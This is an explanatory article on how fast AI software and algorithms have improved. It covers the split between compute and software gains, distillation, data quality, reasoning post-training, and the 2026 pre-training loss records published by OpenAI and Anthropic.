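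A single number doesn't capture differences between companies' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, but several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

The simplest model that divides the yearly improvement between compute and software is *C* = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + *g* × *t*, where *C* is capability, *a* is a constant and *t* is time in years. Here *b* is the capability gained from ten times as much compute, and *g* is the capability gained each year at fixed compute. One year of software progress then raises capability as much as multiplying compute by 10^(*g*/*b*).

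Suppose capability grows by 0.55 units a year while training compute grows 4.1-fold, the historical rate for notable models. The values of *b* below are invented:

| Gain from ten times the compute (*b*) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from software (*g*) | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 17 times |

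If compute is less useful than estimated, more of the improvement is attributed to software, and each unit of that improvement is also equivalent to more compute. A modest error in *b* can therefore shift an estimate across most of the published range. Whitfill found the same weakness in the study of models up to 2023, where better-funded laboratories may also have had better methods.

Ho doubts it is a coincidence that different methods all find algorithms improving by a factor of several a year or more. But the methods aren't independent, since they rely on many of the same benchmark results and guesses about compute. A single comparison gives a lower rate. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Given how other GPT models' scores rise with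 compute, this implies improvement by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho lowers his estimate for this reason, but only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's line measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a model that already exists. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model anyone can build with a given budget. Davidson has heard rumours of frontier gains of 10 times a year, and guesses that AI companies measure frontier progress by comparing each year's methods with the previous year's. Outsiders can't check the figure, because they don't know how last year's methods would have performed with more compute.

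Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, can make catch-up progress much faster than frontier progress. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of its compute to train. On a graph of compute against time, this looks like a 33-fold gain. But DistilBERT could not be trained until BERT existed, and training both models took 103% of BERT's compute.

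Distillation did not advance the frontier in this case. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute, but it doesn't provide a way to build a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, causes the same problem. Estimates usually count only the compute for the final model and leave out the compute used to train and run the model that wrote the text. A complete count would divide that compute among all the models that used the text, but nobody has published the figures.

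The right rate to use depends on the question. A government that wants to know how soon a small group could copy today's best model needs the catch-up rate, with distillation included, since the group could use distillation too. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Ho finds this less surprising if software improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. For a comparison with Moore's Law, the catch-up rate overstates algorithmic progress, because it counts the savings from distillation but not the high cost of training the other developer's model.

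### Better data or better algorithms

If algorithms became 10 times as efficient each year, efficiency would have risen about a million-fold in the almost six years between the language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho calls this hard to believe, because the two designs are not very different. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with newer forms of attention and position encoding, but it is still a Transformer.

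Patel and Han found in their experiments that public methods and data gave only a 44-fold gain over about the same six years. Even a rate of 3 times a year would give a 729-fold gain, about 17 times what they found, and 10 times a year would give a million-fold gain, about 23,000 times what they found. Some of the difference could come from methods that companies keep secret, synthetic data, later phases of training, or improvements that work better at large scale. The rate of 10 times a year may also be too high, or may not apply to the years before 2023.

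Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that data accounts for most of the progress. As Epoch AI summarizes the case, developers used to train on messy web text and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They have also spent heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Millidge's best evidence is the Phi series, small models that did unusually well after training on synthetic text.

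Companies' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves them. Ho accepts that data probably matters more than algorithms, but he isn't convinced that it explains the whole rate of progress. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found very fast progress.

Patel and Han gained far more from data than from models in their experiments, but they think this result undervalues work on models, whose main benefit may have been to make large training runs possible. As networks and computing clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. A method that prevents these problems may save nothing on the small runs in their experiments, yet be necessary for a company to train its largest model.

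Part of the gain that people credit to better data may come from having more of it, as Gundlach suspects for GPT-2. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data probably comes from quality. Their data for 2019 contained about 9 billion tokens, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 7 billion by the Chinchilla formula, so their small models would hardly have repeated any text. For large models, the gain may come more from quantity, because strict filtering leaves too little text and forces developers to repeat it.

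In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes separates new algorithms from other kinds of change, such as engineering that increases chip utilization. That engineering lowers the cost of a run without changing the FLOP it uses, so none of the estimates in this section should include it. Better data does reduce the FLOP needed, and all the estimates include its effect. They are therefore estimates of software progress, and the rate for algorithms alone must be lower unless data contributed nothing.

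The distinction also affects forecasts. No one is producing another body of text as large as the internet, and people can improve a fixed collection only so far. If synthetic data can't extend the supply, progress that depends on data will slow. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data and say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail.

### Reasoning and other post-training

Since late 2024, much of the visible progress has come from post-training, the phases that follow general training on text. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers teach them to do this with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

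According to Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that a model without reasoning would have needed about 10 times as much training compute to match the early reasoning models on GPQA, a set of science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the reasoning models' longer answers, so part of the gain is a shift of computation from training to use.

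A single tenfold gain has a big effect on estimates that cover only a few years. Spread over two years, it equals a gain of about 3.2 times a year. If pre-training methods also improved threefold a year over that period, the total would be about 9.5 times a year, close to Ho's best guess. This is only arithmetic, and the tenfold gain applies only to science and mathematics. But it suggests that the rates for 2023 to 2025 may include an improvement that companies could make only once. To keep up the pace, they would have to find another like it or keep improving reasoning training just as fast.

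There is too little public data on the compute used in post-training for anyone outside the companies to tell how much post-training has improved efficiency. Ho's review found only rough figures. A 2023 study estimated gains of 5 to 30 times for most individual post-training techniques, and Anthropic once informally estimated 3 times a year without explaining the figure. Undisclosed compute also makes models look more efficient than they are. If a model used 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and an undisclosed 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, counting only the pre-training doubles its apparent efficiency.

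Timing can't separate the causes either. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the arrival of reasoning models, but companies began using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and visible reasoning steps within the same few months. There was no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on those conditions, so progress may have been fastest on the kinds of task that companies trained for.

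### OpenAI's record of loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released a much more direct record of its pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, which are its models before post-training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they set safety limits. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

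The chart uses log-perplexity, which is the same quantity as the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report that also gives the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses the same method as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* but a different scale.

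| Model | Year | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.761 to 47%.

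Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors between 4 and 10, according to 机器之心.

Steady growth in compute can't produce such a change. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the loss should fall by less each year. Either effective compute began to grow much faster, or something distorted the measurements.

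### What the loss record cannot separate

More compute, better data and better algorithms all lower loss, and OpenAI's chart gives only dates, so the factor of seven does not show that algorithms improved seven times as fast. Raschka wants to see the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would separate the growth in compute from everything else. That chart still would not separate data from algorithms. Separating them would take experiments like Patel and Han's at a far larger scale.

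The published numbers don't even determine the total gain in effective compute. That depends on the lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and on α, which sets how quickly the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. The table works out the gain for a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76, using invented values for both:

| Lowest possible loss | Effective compute if α = 0.1 | Effective compute if α = 0.05 |
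|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 27 times | 710 times |
| 0.6 | 540 times | 290,000 times |

Gundlach's team measured an α of 0.093 for modern Transformers on web text, but α may differ for code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for about two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together, and the acceleration began at almost exactly that time.

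If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, a quarter of the recent rate. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

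Anthropic's record supports gw's explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the record on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The losses below come from 机器之心's report, and the yearly rates are calculated from them.

| Anthropic's models | Loss | Fall per year |
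|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.313 to 0.250 | 0.020 |
| Mythos Preview to an unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

Even with the unreleased model included, Anthropic's pace only about doubled, while OpenAI's rose about sevenfold. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic. METR suggests the companies differ partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test text, so their losses can't be compared directly. But if a general breakthrough in methods had caused OpenAI's sudden change, Anthropic, its closest rival, might have shown a similar one.

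Measurement problems could also account for some of the bend. Mowshowitz worries that the chart may not correct for a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.82 with the old ones. The chart would then understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the earlier line would be too flat. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. And since the sample is all code, a company could lower this loss by training on more code, without making its models better at predicting other text.

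Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, and many used far less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan concludes algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capability. Laboratories know their own training runs, so this is better evidence than an outsider's guess. However, McCandlish's figure is for single training runs and excludes experiments and the production of synthetic data, which also take a great deal of compute. There is also no breakdown of "algorithmic progress", so it may include better data.

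### Loss and capability

Loss before post-training does not reflect the gains from reasoning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

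The capability score of OpenAI's models rose more slowly in the period when their loss fell. The score gained 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3, or 24 a year, while the loss hardly moved. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it gained 27 points in nineteen months, or 17 a year, while the loss fell by 0.141. The comparison uses only three models, and a point may not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. Still, progress appears to accelerate in 2026 when measured by loss, while the faster period on this index is 2024 and early 2025.

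On December 5, METR researchers proposed an explanation, which Techkoll describes as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's full reports. Models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Benchmarks let models write as much as they need, so better use of long answers can raise scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI may have mainly improved its models' use of long answers up to 2025 and their text prediction in 2026. Pachocki expects more from text prediction, and overfeed.news quotes his view that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.
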